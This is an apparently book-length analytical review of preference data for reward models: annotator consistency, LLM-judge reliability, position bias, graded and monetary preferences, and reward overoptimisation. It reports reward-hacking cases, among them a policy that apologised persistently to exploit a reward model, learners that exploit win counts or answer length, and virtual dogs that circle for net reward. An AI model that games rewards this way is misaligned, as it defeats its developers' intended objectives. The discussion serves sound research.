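The annotator in the earlier example, who picks the preferred response four times in five, gives the same verdict in two rounds of comparisons on 68% of pairs. If the same annotator's ratings are noisier and favour the preferred response only 65% of the time, two rounds of ratings agree on 54.5% of pairs. Ratings and comparisons agree on 59%, so they conflict on 41% even though they measure the same preference. If error rates are constant and two protocols measure the same preference, the agreement between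 them always falls between the rates at which repeated rounds of each protocol agree. Agreement below both rates would be evidence that the protocols measure different things. Nobody repeated either protocol in the crowd-worker study, so this test can't be applied to its 60% disagreement.

### Answers without a settled preference

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many annotations do not record a stable preference, and that developers should check for this before deciding how to combine them. They sort unreliable annotations into three main kinds.

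A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion on the question. The political scientist Philip Converse described non-attitudes in 1964, after finding that people's answers to the same political questions, asked months apart, were often barely correlated. People with no opinion may answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant.

A constructed preference is a judgement that someone forms on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. It reflects something the person cares about, but different wording or context may raise other considerations and change the answer. A measurement artifact is an answer caused by a fault in the task or by an annotator who misunderstood the task or did not read the response.

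Ghafouri and colleagues would discard non-attitudes or give them less weight, improve the questions that produce constructed preferences, and deal with artifacts by fixing the task or screening annotators. More data would average out non-attitudes that vary at random, but not a wording effect that shifts most annotators' answers in the same direction.

Having annotators repeat their own judgements does not show whether they interpret a criterion the same way. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both may repeat their own scores perfectly while measuring different things.

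### Identical responses in PRISM

Ghafouri and colleagues had no planned retest, so they searched two existing datasets for near-repeats. The first was *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), in which 1,500 people from 75 countries held conversations with 21 language models. Participants saw up to four models' responses to their opening message and scored each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a number from 1 to 100 but did not show it. The conversation then continued with the highest-scoring model, which gave two responses to each later message. The scores therefore come from joint evaluation and are not single-item ratings.

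Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model's numerical representations of text to find pairs of similar items that the same person had scored, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent. But in 71 of these the responses were not identical, so different scores may have been reasonable. In an appendix, they report a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold, of which 55% were inconsistent. This pool is probably larger because it includes different responses to the same message.

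The strictest search, limited to repeats of the same message, response and model, found 44 cases in which an annotator's scores differed by 15 to 90 points. The researchers classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a real preference that had not yet settled. One annotator gave a chatbot's standard reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because the answer can seem either balanced or evasive. A third gave 47 and 1 to a response that only repeated the user's message.

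These cases show that large inconsistencies occur, but not how often, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. The classification also depends on their view of which content people could have preferences about. They counted all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar messages as non-attitudes because they could think of no preference that would explain them, but careless movements of the slider could also have produced these inconsistencies.

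Ghafouri and colleagues describe the repeated scores as coming from different occasions, but PRISM's design makes this doubtful. If a model answered a simple message the same way twice, two identical responses would have appeared on one screen. Many of the 44 cases may have arisen this way, and they then wouldn't be evidence of whether preferences last. The scores would still be inconsistent, because hiding the numbers from raters made it hard to repeat a score exactly but doesn't explain a gap of 50 points.

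Other evidence suggests that people's general wishes are more stable than their scores. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 of the participants returned after two years and reread their own description of how an AI system should behave. Of these, 92.0% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. But agreeing with a statement one has written is easier than reproducing it, and someone with firm general principles may still be unsure how to score a particular answer.

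### Wording and harm ratings

The second dataset comes closer to single-item rating. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100. The annotators judged requests to a chatbot, not its responses. They saw a question about the weather as an example of 0 and a request for help with child trafficking as an example of 100.

No prompt appeared twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for prompts with similar meanings. They found seven pairs of prompts, which gave 673 pairs of ratings, each pair from one person. In 240 of these (35.7%), the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. This figure overstates the inconsistency, because the researchers judged one prompt to be more harmful in four of the seven pairs. In about 106 of the 240 cases, the prompt they judged more harmful scored higher, as expected.

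The other three pairs are a better test because the researchers judged the two prompts in each pair to be equivalent. Annotators' ratings of the two prompts differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. In the pair about finding weaknesses in an app, 22.2% of annotators gave ratings that far apart. The average ratings for those two prompts were almost equal, at 48.2 and 49.3, so the individual differences largely cancelled out, as random error would.

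Two requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems had a different result. One annotator rated them 100 and 0, and the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. Random error is unlikely to produce a 15-point difference between averages over about 90 people. The wording evidently influenced many annotators in the same direction, which fits a constructed preference. But one prompt mentioned ignoring alarms and the other maximising power output, so some annotators may have thought the one about alarms was more reckless.

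### Noise or different views

Ghafouri and colleagues also scored each annotator's overall inconsistency. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as child harm or privacy, and calculated

inconsistency = variance of a person's ratings within a theme / expected variance of the same number of that person's ratings drawn at random

Ghafouri and colleagues took a ratio well below 1 as a sign of structured preferences and a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent ones. Annotators with below-median ratios rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the rest did. The correlation between a person's ratio and their average harm rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is not symmetric noise, since less consistent annotators tended to rate prompts as less harmful.

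The ratio, however, measures how much a person's ratings vary across different prompts on one theme, not whether they would give the same prompt the same rating twice. Li and colleagues deliberately included mild and severe prompts. Suppose a theme has five prompts of increasing severity, and two annotators would each repeat their own ratings exactly. One gives all five prompts 90 because the subject itself is alarming. The other gives them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. If both also use the whole scale on other themes, the first has a ratio of 0 and the second a ratio of about 1. The second annotator looks as inconsistent as someone answering at random, and also looks more permissive because their average is 50 rather than 90. Removing high-ratio annotators could therefore remove people who distinguish carefully between mild and severe requests.

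The reported effects of filtering are also smaller than the headline figures. The 13.2 points are the gap between the two halves of the annotators, so dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by half as much, or about 6.6 points. According to the abstract, filtering also flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. The researchers obtained these labels by repeatedly drawing five annotators and checking whether most of them rated a prompt above 50. Using only low-ratio annotators flipped 17 of the 150 labels (11.3%), and using only high-ratio annotators flipped 11 (7.3%). The 18.6% seems to be the sum of the two. Many prompts were borderline by design, so even random halves of the annotators would probably disagree on some labels.

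The correlation of −0.65 suggests that filtering changes the range of views among annotators as well as removing noise, because it removes many of the more lenient people. Ghafouri and colleagues found that characteristics such as age, income and politics hardly predict the ratio, so filtering does not simply exclude one demographic group. But it could still remove a point of view without changing the demographic mix, because people within a group also differ in how harmful they find a request. Li and colleagues found that more educated, male and liberal annotators gave lower harm ratings, while those with more experience of online toxicity gave higher ones. These and other traits together explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the model included combinations of traits.

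A planned retest would show whether the lenient annotators give the same low ratings again. If they do, their leniency is a stable view, and a developer who removes them is choosing whose values to train on. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 others in between so that annotators can't simply recall their answers. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 annotation budget.

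Neither dataset can show that ratings are less consistent than comparisons, because neither analysis includes comparisons of the same items. A 15-point change in a score also has no direct equivalent in a choice between two responses. It would not change the order of two responses 40 points apart, but it could reverse the order of two that were 10 points apart, and a repeated comparison of two such close responses might reverse as well.

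PRISM-X allows a closer test because its participants both scored and ranked the same four conversations with different models. Kendall's tau between a person's ranking and the order implied by their scores was 0.57, so about 21% of pairs were reversed, ignoring ties. The two methods gave the same favourite in 68.8% of trials, compared with 25% by chance. Participants could see all four conversations and made both judgements in one sitting, so changes of context or taste are unlikely to explain the conflicts. Either the form of the question mattered or people made slips, and repeating the ranking would have shown how much slips contributed.

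### Repeated verdicts from LLM judges

Repeating a question is much easier with an LLM judge, which doesn't remember its earlier answer when each request is separate. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, tested two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, on pairs of answers to 29 questions. Each judge compared every pair 50 times, in random order, and scored each answer alone 50 times from 1 to 10. The pairs were deliberately close, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4.

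On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a pair differed from its own majority verdict on that pair. Two single runs contradict each other more often, roughly one time in five. Reversal rates varied widely between questions. About half had almost no reversals, while one reached 56%, which is possible because the judge could also declare a tie. The judges' average scores for the two answers differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points, and neither judge scored one set of answers significantly higher overall. Yagubyan concludes that forced choices can produce an apparent winner when the difference between answers is weak or non-existent.

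A judge can often reverse its verdicts on close pairs without being incoherent. Under Thurstone's model, a judge with fixed values and noisy impressions would split evenly between two equally good answers. The reversals do show that a single verdict is weak evidence when answers are close. The majority verdict from 11 runs matched the 50-run verdict 95% of the time on average, but even 50 runs were not enough for the hardest questions.

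On these pairs, single comparisons were probably more repeatable than single scores. The stable averages aren't evidence that scoring is more repeatable, because each combines 50 scores. A single score varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. If that noise is the same for both answers, two single scores would reverse the answers' long-run order about 41% of the time for a gap of 0.19 and 34% for a gap of 0.36, ignoring ties. A single comparison differed from the majority result for its pair only 13.6% of the time. The comparisons may also have reflected differences that the scale had little room to record, since both answers were already near the top of it.

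Randomness in how the models generate text caused much of the variation. Reducing the sampling temperature, which controls this randomness, from 1 to 0 lowered the reversal rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Eliminating randomness would still leave verdicts dependent on the wording of the instructions and the choice of judge. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning altered the majority verdict in five of 20 tests. The two judges' majority verdicts differed on seven of the 29 questions, and on three of these GPT-4.1-mini declared a tie where GPT-4o-mini picked a winner.

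### Which design ranks systems dependably

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, studied repetition across judges by testing whether another judge would rank AI systems the same way. Nine LLM judges scored answers from 42 systems (14 models with three prompt set-ups each) on a generic scale from 0 to 5. The questions came from three public benchmarks (MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2) and a set that Anand built.

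Some variation in the scores comes from real differences between systems, and some from judges' individual tastes. If one judge likes bullet points, a system that uses them gains an advantage on every question, so asking more questions does not remove it. With one judge and unlimited questions, the highest possible reliability is

ceiling = V / (V + T)

where V is the variance between systems and T is the variance due to judges favouring different systems. On MT-Bench the ceiling was 0.600, which means that T was two-thirds as large as V.

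In the pairwise design, four judges compared each of 12 systems with a fixed baseline model on 24 questions, with each pair shown in both orders. The main analysis excluded one system because its data were incomplete. V was 0.0801 and T was 0.0011, which gives a ceiling of 0.986.

| Design | Ceiling with one judge |
|---|---|
| Generic 0–5 score, nine judges | 0.600 to 0.792 |
| Generic 0–5 score, six current judges | 0.798 to 0.929 |
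| MT-Bench's own scoring instructions | 0.798 |
| Pairwise, both orders | 0.986 |
| Pairwise, without models from 2023 | 0.954 to 0.974 |

Generic scoring was the least reliable design, but the size of its disadvantage depends on the judges. Removing a deliberately weak model, an outdated one and a duplicate from the nine judges raised the scoring ceilings considerably. Better instructions also helped. On matched material, MT-Bench's own template, which has a 1–10 scale and supplies reference answers for some questions, raised the ceiling from 0.623 to 0.798. This fits the evaluability hypothesis, since a reference answer gives the judge something to compare a response with, though the wider scale may also have contributed.

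The two designs cannot be compared exactly, because the pairwise test used fewer systems, questions and judges. The pairwise ceiling has a 95% interval from 0.934 to 1.000, or from 0.824 to 0.983 without the 2023 models. The second interval overlaps with the scoring ceilings for current judges. The results favour pairwise comparison, but scoring can come close with a good judge and a well-chosen set of questions.

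Yagubyan and Anand reach compatible results because they measure different things. Yagubyan asks whether a judge will repeat its verdict on two close answers, and Anand asks whether many verdicts together rank systems in an order that other judges would reproduce. Pairwise judging can be unreliable for a single close pair and still produce a dependable ranking, because random reversals mostly average out over many questions. At the rate Yagubyan found, they would change a system's win rate over 500 questions by only about 1.5 percentage points from run to run. A judge's consistent preference for one system does not average out.

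### Position bias

Pairwise comparisons have their own systematic error, because the order of the answers affects which one wins. In Anand's test, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when the same judges saw its answer first rather than second. The advantage reached 25 points for one system. The median improvement in 53 published win-rate comparisons was 7.0 points, so showing the answers in a fixed order could create or hide an improvement of typical size.

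Yagubyan also infers position bias from GPT-4o-mini's preference for answer A on 21 of the 29 questions. But GPT-4o-mini had written answer A in every pair, so it may have favoured its own writing, as Yagubyan acknowledges. Anand avoids this problem by showing the same answers in both orders.

Developers can cancel the average advantage of appearing in one position by presenting each pair in both orders. Randomizing the order also prevents a reward model from learning the bias as a feature of the text, though it adds noise. The reward model can learn the bias if the order is linked to the content, as when a developer always shows the newer model's answer first.

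People seem much less affected by position. In PRISM-X, participants gave the four screen positions 24.1%, 23.2%, 24.1% and 28.6% of first-place rankings, where chance would give each 25%. Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, play the part of each participant and rank the same conversations. It ranked the first conversation top in 33.8% of trials and the last conversation top in 15.0%. When it held its own conversations with the four models before ranking them, the figures were 44.9% and 7.2%.

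The simulated rankings also predicted individual preferences poorly. Their average tau with the real participants' rankings was 0.22, compared with 0.57 between the participants' own scores and rankings. GPT-4o still recovered the overall order of the four models almost exactly, so an LLM judge can reproduce a population's average preferences without showing how consistent any one person is.

In scoring tasks, people may be less dependable than LLM judges. Anand reanalysed scores for 16 summarisation systems and measured how much individual judges favoured particular systems, relative to the real differences between systems. The ratio was 0.07 to 0.13 for LLM judges, 0.34 for experts and 0.67 for crowd workers. Comparison could therefore help people more than it helps LLM judges, but the dataset had only scores, so it can't show whether it does. The memory study described earlier measured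 how often people made the same choice when they repeated a comparison. A matching figure for single-item ratings would require the same people to score the same responses twice, one response at a time.

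## What scores add to comparisons: HelpSteer2 and willingness to pay

Developers can collect both scores and comparisons from the same annotators. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference project collected scores and graded preferences for the same responses and trained reward models on each kind of data. An ordering does not record how much better the preferred response is, so two researchers at MIT asked annotators to state the size of each improvement as an amount of money.

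### How the HelpSteer2 annotators worked

Wang and colleagues had three to five annotators compare two responses to each prompt. Each annotator scored both responses on a five-point scale from 0 to 4, then chose the better one and marked it "slightly better", "better" or "much better". Annotators could not declare a tie, and they explained their choices in writing. The guidelines reserved "slightly better" for minor differences and matters of taste, and gave a correct answer paired with an incorrect one as an example of "much better".

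Wang and colleagues describe the scores as individual ratings, but annotators scored the responses side by side, so the dataset can't show whether single-item ratings conflict with comparisons. It does show that direct comparisons add information to side-by-side scores. The difference between two responses' helpfulness scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the graded preference, but annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal scores, since a five-point scale can't record small differences.

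For each pair, the researchers kept the three most similar preferences, averaged them and rounded the result. They dropped 10% of pairs because even these three preferences differed widely, then 22% of the rest because the average rounded to zero, leaving 7,118 pairs. Agreement between annotators, measured by a version of Cohen's kappa, rose from 0.489 to 0.878. Much of that rise comes from discarding the annotations that disagreed, so 0.878 is not a good estimate of how well a new annotator would agree with the others.

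### Three losses for graded preferences

The regression models used squared error on the scores, and the plain Bradley-Terry model used only the winner of each pair. Two further losses use the strength of the preference, m, which is 1, 2 or 3:

margin loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

scaled loss = −m × log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The margin loss pushes the model towards a larger gap when the preference is stronger. The scaled loss, which Wang and colleagues introduced, is equivalent to repeating a pair m times in the training data. If annotators called one response much better (m = 3) and the model puts it one unit ahead, the plain loss is 0.31, the scaled loss 0.94 and the margin loss 2.13. The margin loss therefore penalises the model heavily even though it ranked the pair correctly. If the model instead puts the wrong response three units ahead, the losses are 3.05, 9.15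 and 6.00 respectively.

Weighting comparisons by preference strength can reverse what a reward model learns. If annotators slightly prefer the more detailed answer in six of ten similar pairs and much prefer the briefer one in the other four, the plain loss leads to a reward gap of 0.41 in favour of detail. The scaled loss gives each slight preference a weight of one and each strong preference a weight of three. The totals are then six for detail and twelve for brevity, which leads to a gap of 0.69 in favour of brevity.

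Wang and colleagues trained all the models from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and tested them on RewardBench. Each of the benchmark's 2,985 tasks pairs a better response with a worse one, and the benchmark measures how often a reward model scores the better one higher. They trained some Bradley-Terry models in two stages, starting from the regression model already trained on the helpfulness scores.

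| Reward model | Trained from Llama | Trained from the regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on five qualities | 92.4 | – |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0 | – |
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The best model trained on scores and the best trained on comparisons performed about equally, at 93.0 and 92.7. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the data matters little as long as training uses the strength of each preference. A model trained on both kinds of data reached 93.7. Moving its weights further in the direction that the second stage of training had taken them raised this to 94.1, the highest of more than 140 models on 1 October 2024.

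Another test suggests that the annotators' comparisons contributed something the scores lacked. When the researchers derived the second-stage comparisons from the scores instead, the result was 92.9, no better than regression alone.

These differences are small. With 2,985 tasks, each score has a standard error of about half a point. The researchers also tried three learning rates for each model, tested up to four checkpoints per rate, and reported the one with the highest RewardBench score. This inflates the results, as best-of-n selection does. Removing 42 training prompts that partly overlapped with the benchmark lowered the combined model's score from 93.7 to 93.3. The combined model's 0.7-point advantage over regression is therefore only weak evidence that combining the two kinds of data helps.

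Strengths made even less difference to the trained policies. Wang and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model and trains the policy to make chosen responses more probable relative to rejected ones. On AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, two tests judged by an LLM, plain DPO scored 40.4 and 52.8, and scaled DPO scored 41.0 and 52.9. Replacing the annotators' comparisons with ones derived from their scores lowered plain DPO's results to 32.6 and 47.7.

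### What later datasets and benchmarks found

NVIDIA kept graded preferences and the scaled loss for its next dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference*. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected more than 40,000 comparisons from over 6,400 annotators, including specialists in science and programming. They no longer considered RewardBench relevant for the strongest reward models, because top scores had passed 95% and superficial clues gave away some answers. In the mathematics tasks, for example, the correct and incorrect responses presented their final answers in different formats.

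The 2024 model that had scored 94.1 on RewardBench scored 70.7 on RM-Bench, a newer benchmark. On RM-Bench's hard tasks, where the worse response is longer or more heavily formatted, it scored 48.0, slightly below the 50 expected from guessing. The 2024 comparison of losses used only RewardBench, so it can't show which loss produces models that are least misled by length and formatting.

Reward models trained on the newer data did better, with a best RM-Bench score of 82.4. Part of the improvement came from a newer base model, since that model scored 77.3 when trained on the HelpSteer2 comparisons.

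### Why orderings can select the wrong model

HelpSteer2's preference strengths have only three levels. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that developers need to know how large improvements are on a scale that means the same thing for every prompt. In their example, two models answer three prompts. Model A avoids a dangerous medical error on one, which is worth 100 units to the developer. Model B has slightly better spelling and style on the other two, worth 0.2 units each. B wins two of the three comparisons, although A is better overall by 99.6 units.

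They prove that no algorithm can reliably avoid this mistake if it receives only orderings. Suppose that two models differ on two prompts, with one model better on the first and the other better on the second. Two developers agree on this, but one cares more about the first prompt and the other cares more about the second. Both developers would produce the same comparisons, so the algorithm would select the same model for both, and that model would be wrong for one of them. More comparisons would not help, because the developers would agree on those too.

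The theorem shows that every such algorithm fails for some developer, but not how often. If one policy can give the best available response to every prompt, there is no conflict. Trade-offs arise because a policy has limited capacity and the usual training penalty discourages large changes. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 examples through a DPO run and found that the loss on 27 of them ended higher than it began, even though the average loss fell. Training therefore trades some examples against others, though a higher loss doesn't prove that the policy's responses got worse.

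A Bradley-Terry model infers a larger gap between two responses when more annotators agree on which is better, so the size of the gap reflects agreement rather than importance. Nearly everyone prefers a text without an obvious spelling error, and nearly everyone prefers correct medical advice to dangerous advice, so the model would assign large gaps to both improvements. Most datasets also contain only one comparison of each pair, so the model has to infer agreement from similar pairs.

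Graded preferences can have the same ambiguity. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan et al., 2024) proposes telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the response. Training on five levels instead of two raised RewardBench accuracy from 76.7% to 81.0% for one small model and from 82.4% to 85.8% for another. A reward model generated the labels, so the experiment doesn't show that people can estimate such percentages. Such labels would also reduce noise without recording how important the difference is. HelpSteer2's guidelines come closer to recording importance, but they assign "much better" to a correct answer over a wrong one whether the question is about trivia or medicine.

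Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, reach a stronger result by treating training as an election. The prompts are the voters, and the strategies a model could use to answer them are the candidates. In their simplest case, the model can't distinguish three prompts and must use one strategy for all of them. Standard reward learning then selects the winner of a Borda count, in which a strategy earns two points for each first place and one for each second place. The following values fit their example:

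| Strategy | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total value | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3 |

Strategy C has the highest total value but never comes first, so A wins. Zhao and colleagues think careful reasoning resembles C, because checking and backtracking make an answer slightly worse on easy problems and much better when a direct attempt would fail. If the model could recognise the third prompt, it would get 3.0 by using B there and A on the others, and orderings would be enough to find that solution.

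Their general theorem covers any pretrained model and any algorithm that learns from orderings, even with unlimited data and no noise. For some set of values, the best achievable model is better than the selected one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. This too is a worst case, so it doesn't predict the typical loss.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

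Whitfill and Slocum borrowed a method from economics to measure the sizes of improvements, which comparisons leave out. Annotators ranked two responses and stated their willingness to pay, the most they would spend to get the better response instead of the worse one. No money changed hands. The paper's opening figure describes annotators dividing a fixed budget across prompts, but according to the instructions in the appendix, they were to state a separate amount for each improvement, and fixed budgets are listed in the conclusion as future work. In some versions, annotators stated how large an improvement was relative to a reference improvement worth 1.

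Five annotators gave more than 25,000 of these judgements on conversations from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset. In one example with a high value, the worse response to a question about data structures was just "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error message. In an example with a low value, both responses explained the term "nuclear family", but the better one was more formal and informative.

Whitfill and Slocum prefer money to an ordinary rating scale because $5 is worth five times as much as $1, whereas a score of 5 does not mean five times the quality of a score of 1. Each amount also describes the difference between two responses seen side by side, so it is not a single-item rating. The method needs only this difference, because adding a constant to every reward for the same prompt doesn't change which policy is best. A developer can therefore make these trade-offs without knowing how good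 either response is on its own.

For training, they changed DPO so that the policy has to match the stated amount w:

loss = (r(preferred) − r(other) − w)²

where r is the reward implied by how much more probable the policy has made a response than the original model did. Plain DPO always gains from widening the gap between two responses. With the new loss, a small improvement needs only a small gap, and widening it further increases the loss.

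### What training on the amounts changed

In the first of three experiments, annotators judged pairs of models that differed on three prompts. They gave orderings and amounts for each prompt and said which model they preferred overall. Training on amounts favoured the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for training on orderings. The difference of 7.0 points is almost five times its standard error and supports the central argument, though orderings also usually led to the right model. Whitfill and Slocum had piloted several versions of this experiment and expanded the one with promising results, so 7.0 points may overstate the effect.

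In the second experiment, the same reward model supplied the amounts and evaluated the results. Training on amounts gave a 50% higher average reward than training on orderings, and most of the advantage came from pairs with large differences. Because these amounts matched the evaluator's values more closely than people's stated amounts would, the experiment shows the possible benefit of accurate amounts.

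The third experiment used the real annotations to train Mistral-7B, a small language model:

| Measure | Trained on orderings | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, differences of substance only | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, differences of style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

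The two policies ordered about the same share of pairs correctly, but the one trained on amounts did better on the pairs that annotators valued most. Whitfill and Slocum conclude that this policy prioritized important improvements. The results are consistent with that conclusion, but both policies were close to the 50% expected from guessing, and the paper gives no margins of error for these results.

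The results also depend on β, which controls how closely training keeps the policy to the original model. With β at 0.01 instead of 0.1, the policy trained on amounts favoured the preferred response 65.0% of the time, against 50.0% for the one trained on orderings. That difference can't come from priorities alone, because this measure gives every pair the same weight. With β at 0.25, both fell to 34.0%.

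### Many small wins and one serious error

A policy can exploit a reward that counts wins without measuring their size. Suppose a change to the policy improves the style of 50 answers by 0.2 units each, but introduces a medical error that loses 100 units in one other answer. The change lowers the total value by 90 units, but a policy rewarded for the number of wins would adopt it because it wins 50 of 51 comparisons.

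Graded scales help only a little. The scaled loss gives the medical error at most three times the weight of a slight preference, and the largest gap on a five-point scale is four times the smallest. In both cases, 50 small wins outweigh the error, and only a scale with a very wide range would reverse the decision.

Here every comparison is correct, and all fit a single scale of value. The policy gains reward because the comparisons don't record how large the differences are, so making the judgements more coherent would not solve the problem.

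A developer who knows which errors are serious can tell annotators to penalise them heavily. As Zhao and colleagues point out, this doesn't help when nobody knows in advance which behaviour leads to good outcomes. The results on style and substance suggest that orderings may lead training to favour small improvements, but Whitfill and Slocum didn't measure how often the trained policies made rare, serious errors.

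### How large the calibration problems were

Asking annotators how much better one response is than another brings back the problem that they have different standards. One annotator may say $5 where another would say $50 for the same difference, and the squared-error loss gives large amounts a lot of influence. Whitfill and Slocum divided each annotator's amounts by that annotator's standard deviation. Like corrections for strict and lenient raters, this works only if all annotators judged a similar mix of pairs.

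On a small set of shared examples, the annotators' judgements matched about 67% of the time. The paper doesn't report how far apart their amounts were for the same pair, which is needed to measure calibration. Only one annotator judged each example in the training data. After the correction, the combined amounts had a single smooth peak, but that could happen even if annotators disagreed about which improvements were large.

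Whitfill and Slocum also note that the amounts did not follow the logistic curve in the Bradley-Terry model. This is weak evidence against the model, because the curve describes the noise in repeated judgements of one pair, not how the gaps vary from pair to pair.

There is better evidence that the amounts contain some real information. A model trained on them predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on orderings, although it had the advantage of being tested on the kind of data it was trained on. Annotators reported that stating an amount made each judgement take only about 6% to 10% longer.

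HelpSteer's graded preferences had calibration problems too. The combined model's RewardBench score fell from 93.7 to 92.7 when Wang and colleagues kept the widely disputed pairs in the 2024 data, and to 92.3 when they also used every annotation instead of the three most similar. In HelpSteer3, one company's annotators often gave strong preferences, while those from another, who handled the multilingual data, more often gave slight ones. The companies may have trained their annotators differently, or the multilingual prompts may have been easier, with smaller differences between the responses. If training caused the difference, the scaled loss would give the first company's judgements more weight for no good reason.

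### Whether accurate reward models withstand optimisation

Most reward-model benchmarks count how many pairs a model puts in the right order, so they have the same limitation as training on orderings. A reward model could score 94% and still fail on the few pairs where a mistake is most harmful. Benchmark tasks are also fixed in advance, whereas a policy in training keeps producing new responses and moves towards any that the reward model overrates. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. The policy apologised persistently until training collapsed.

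A reward model's accuracy predicts its performance fairly well when it chooses from a small number of responses. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) introduced *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark on which models score about 20 points lower than on the original. They then used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 responses on several standard tests. Accuracy on the benchmark had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the selected responses. But choosing from 16 responses is much weaker selection than choosing from the thousands of candidates in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

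Reinforcement learning gave a different result. Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 reward models and found that reward models with accuracies from 49.8 to 68.5 worked about equally well if they suited the training set-up. Some of the most accurate often failed to improve the policy because they came from a different base model than it did. The researchers conclude that accuracy is necessary for good training but not sufficient. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) reports a negative correlation between accuracy on RewardBench 2 and how much the trained policy improved, as measured by a separate reward model.

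HelpSteer3 provides another example. The researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with three reward models:

| Reward model | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, hard tasks | Trained policy on Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 model from 2024 | 70.7 | 48.0 | 80.7 |
| HelpSteer3, English | 79.9 | 71.1 | 87.0 |
| HelpSteer3, multilingual | 82.4 | 80.0 | 69.8 |

The most accurate reward model produced the weakest policy, though that policy still scored higher than the untrained model's 62.4. The researchers changed the training prompts along with the reward model, and multilingual prompts may have helped less on tests that are mostly in English.

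The Arena-Hard scores may be misleading, because they come from an LLM judge. The English reward model's accuracy fell by 24.8 points when the worse response was long instead of short, compared with 6.4 for the multilingual model. If the LLM judge also favours long answers, the English model's policy could have gained partly by writing longer answers. Having people compare the policies' answers at equal length and at several stages of training would help to separate this effect from real improvement.

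## Dog-training experiments: human rewards that pay a learner to go in circles

A series of experiments with virtual dogs provides a clear case of a policy exploiting human ratings, which none of the chatbot studies so far has done. People scored the dogs' steps one at a time, and learners designed to maximize total reward paced around outside the house they were supposed to enter. Most of the individual scores were sensible, but adding them up led to this behavior.

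### Scoring one step at a time

*Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) describes a small game on a grid of nine tiles. A dog starts in the bottom left corner. A path runs up the left side and along the top to a house in the top right corner, and the other four tiles are a garden. The trainer has to get the dog into the house without letting it walk through the garden. The shortest route takes four steps: up, up, right and right.

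In the first experiment, 39 online workers each saw 24 dogs take a single step and responded to each dog on a slider. The slider ran from a mild electric shock, through scolding, doing nothing and praise, to a few treats, and the researchers recorded their responses on a scale from −1 to +1. The 24 trials covered every possible step on the grid, so the researchers could later work out the reward a dog would get on any route.

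The researchers were interested in a six-step loop in which the dog takes three steps along the path, turns down into the garden, takes another step through it, and steps back out onto the starting tile. The average participant's scores for these steps added up to +1.20, and the total was positive for 36 of the 39 participants. About nine in ten also thought a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all. So by the participants' own account, a dog that cared about praise would have a reason to walk the loop.

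A loop of actions like this, which returns a learner to its starting point with a net gain, is a positive reward cycle. It is different from a cycle of preferences. No participant saw a dog walk the loop or scored it. As with the dinnerware, the mistake appears only when someone combines people's separate judgements.

### What a lap is worth

Suppose that a trainer gives 0.5 for each correct step along the path and for leaving the garden, −0.5 for each step into or through the garden, and 1 for entering the house. The loop contains four rewards and two punishments:

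4 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = +1

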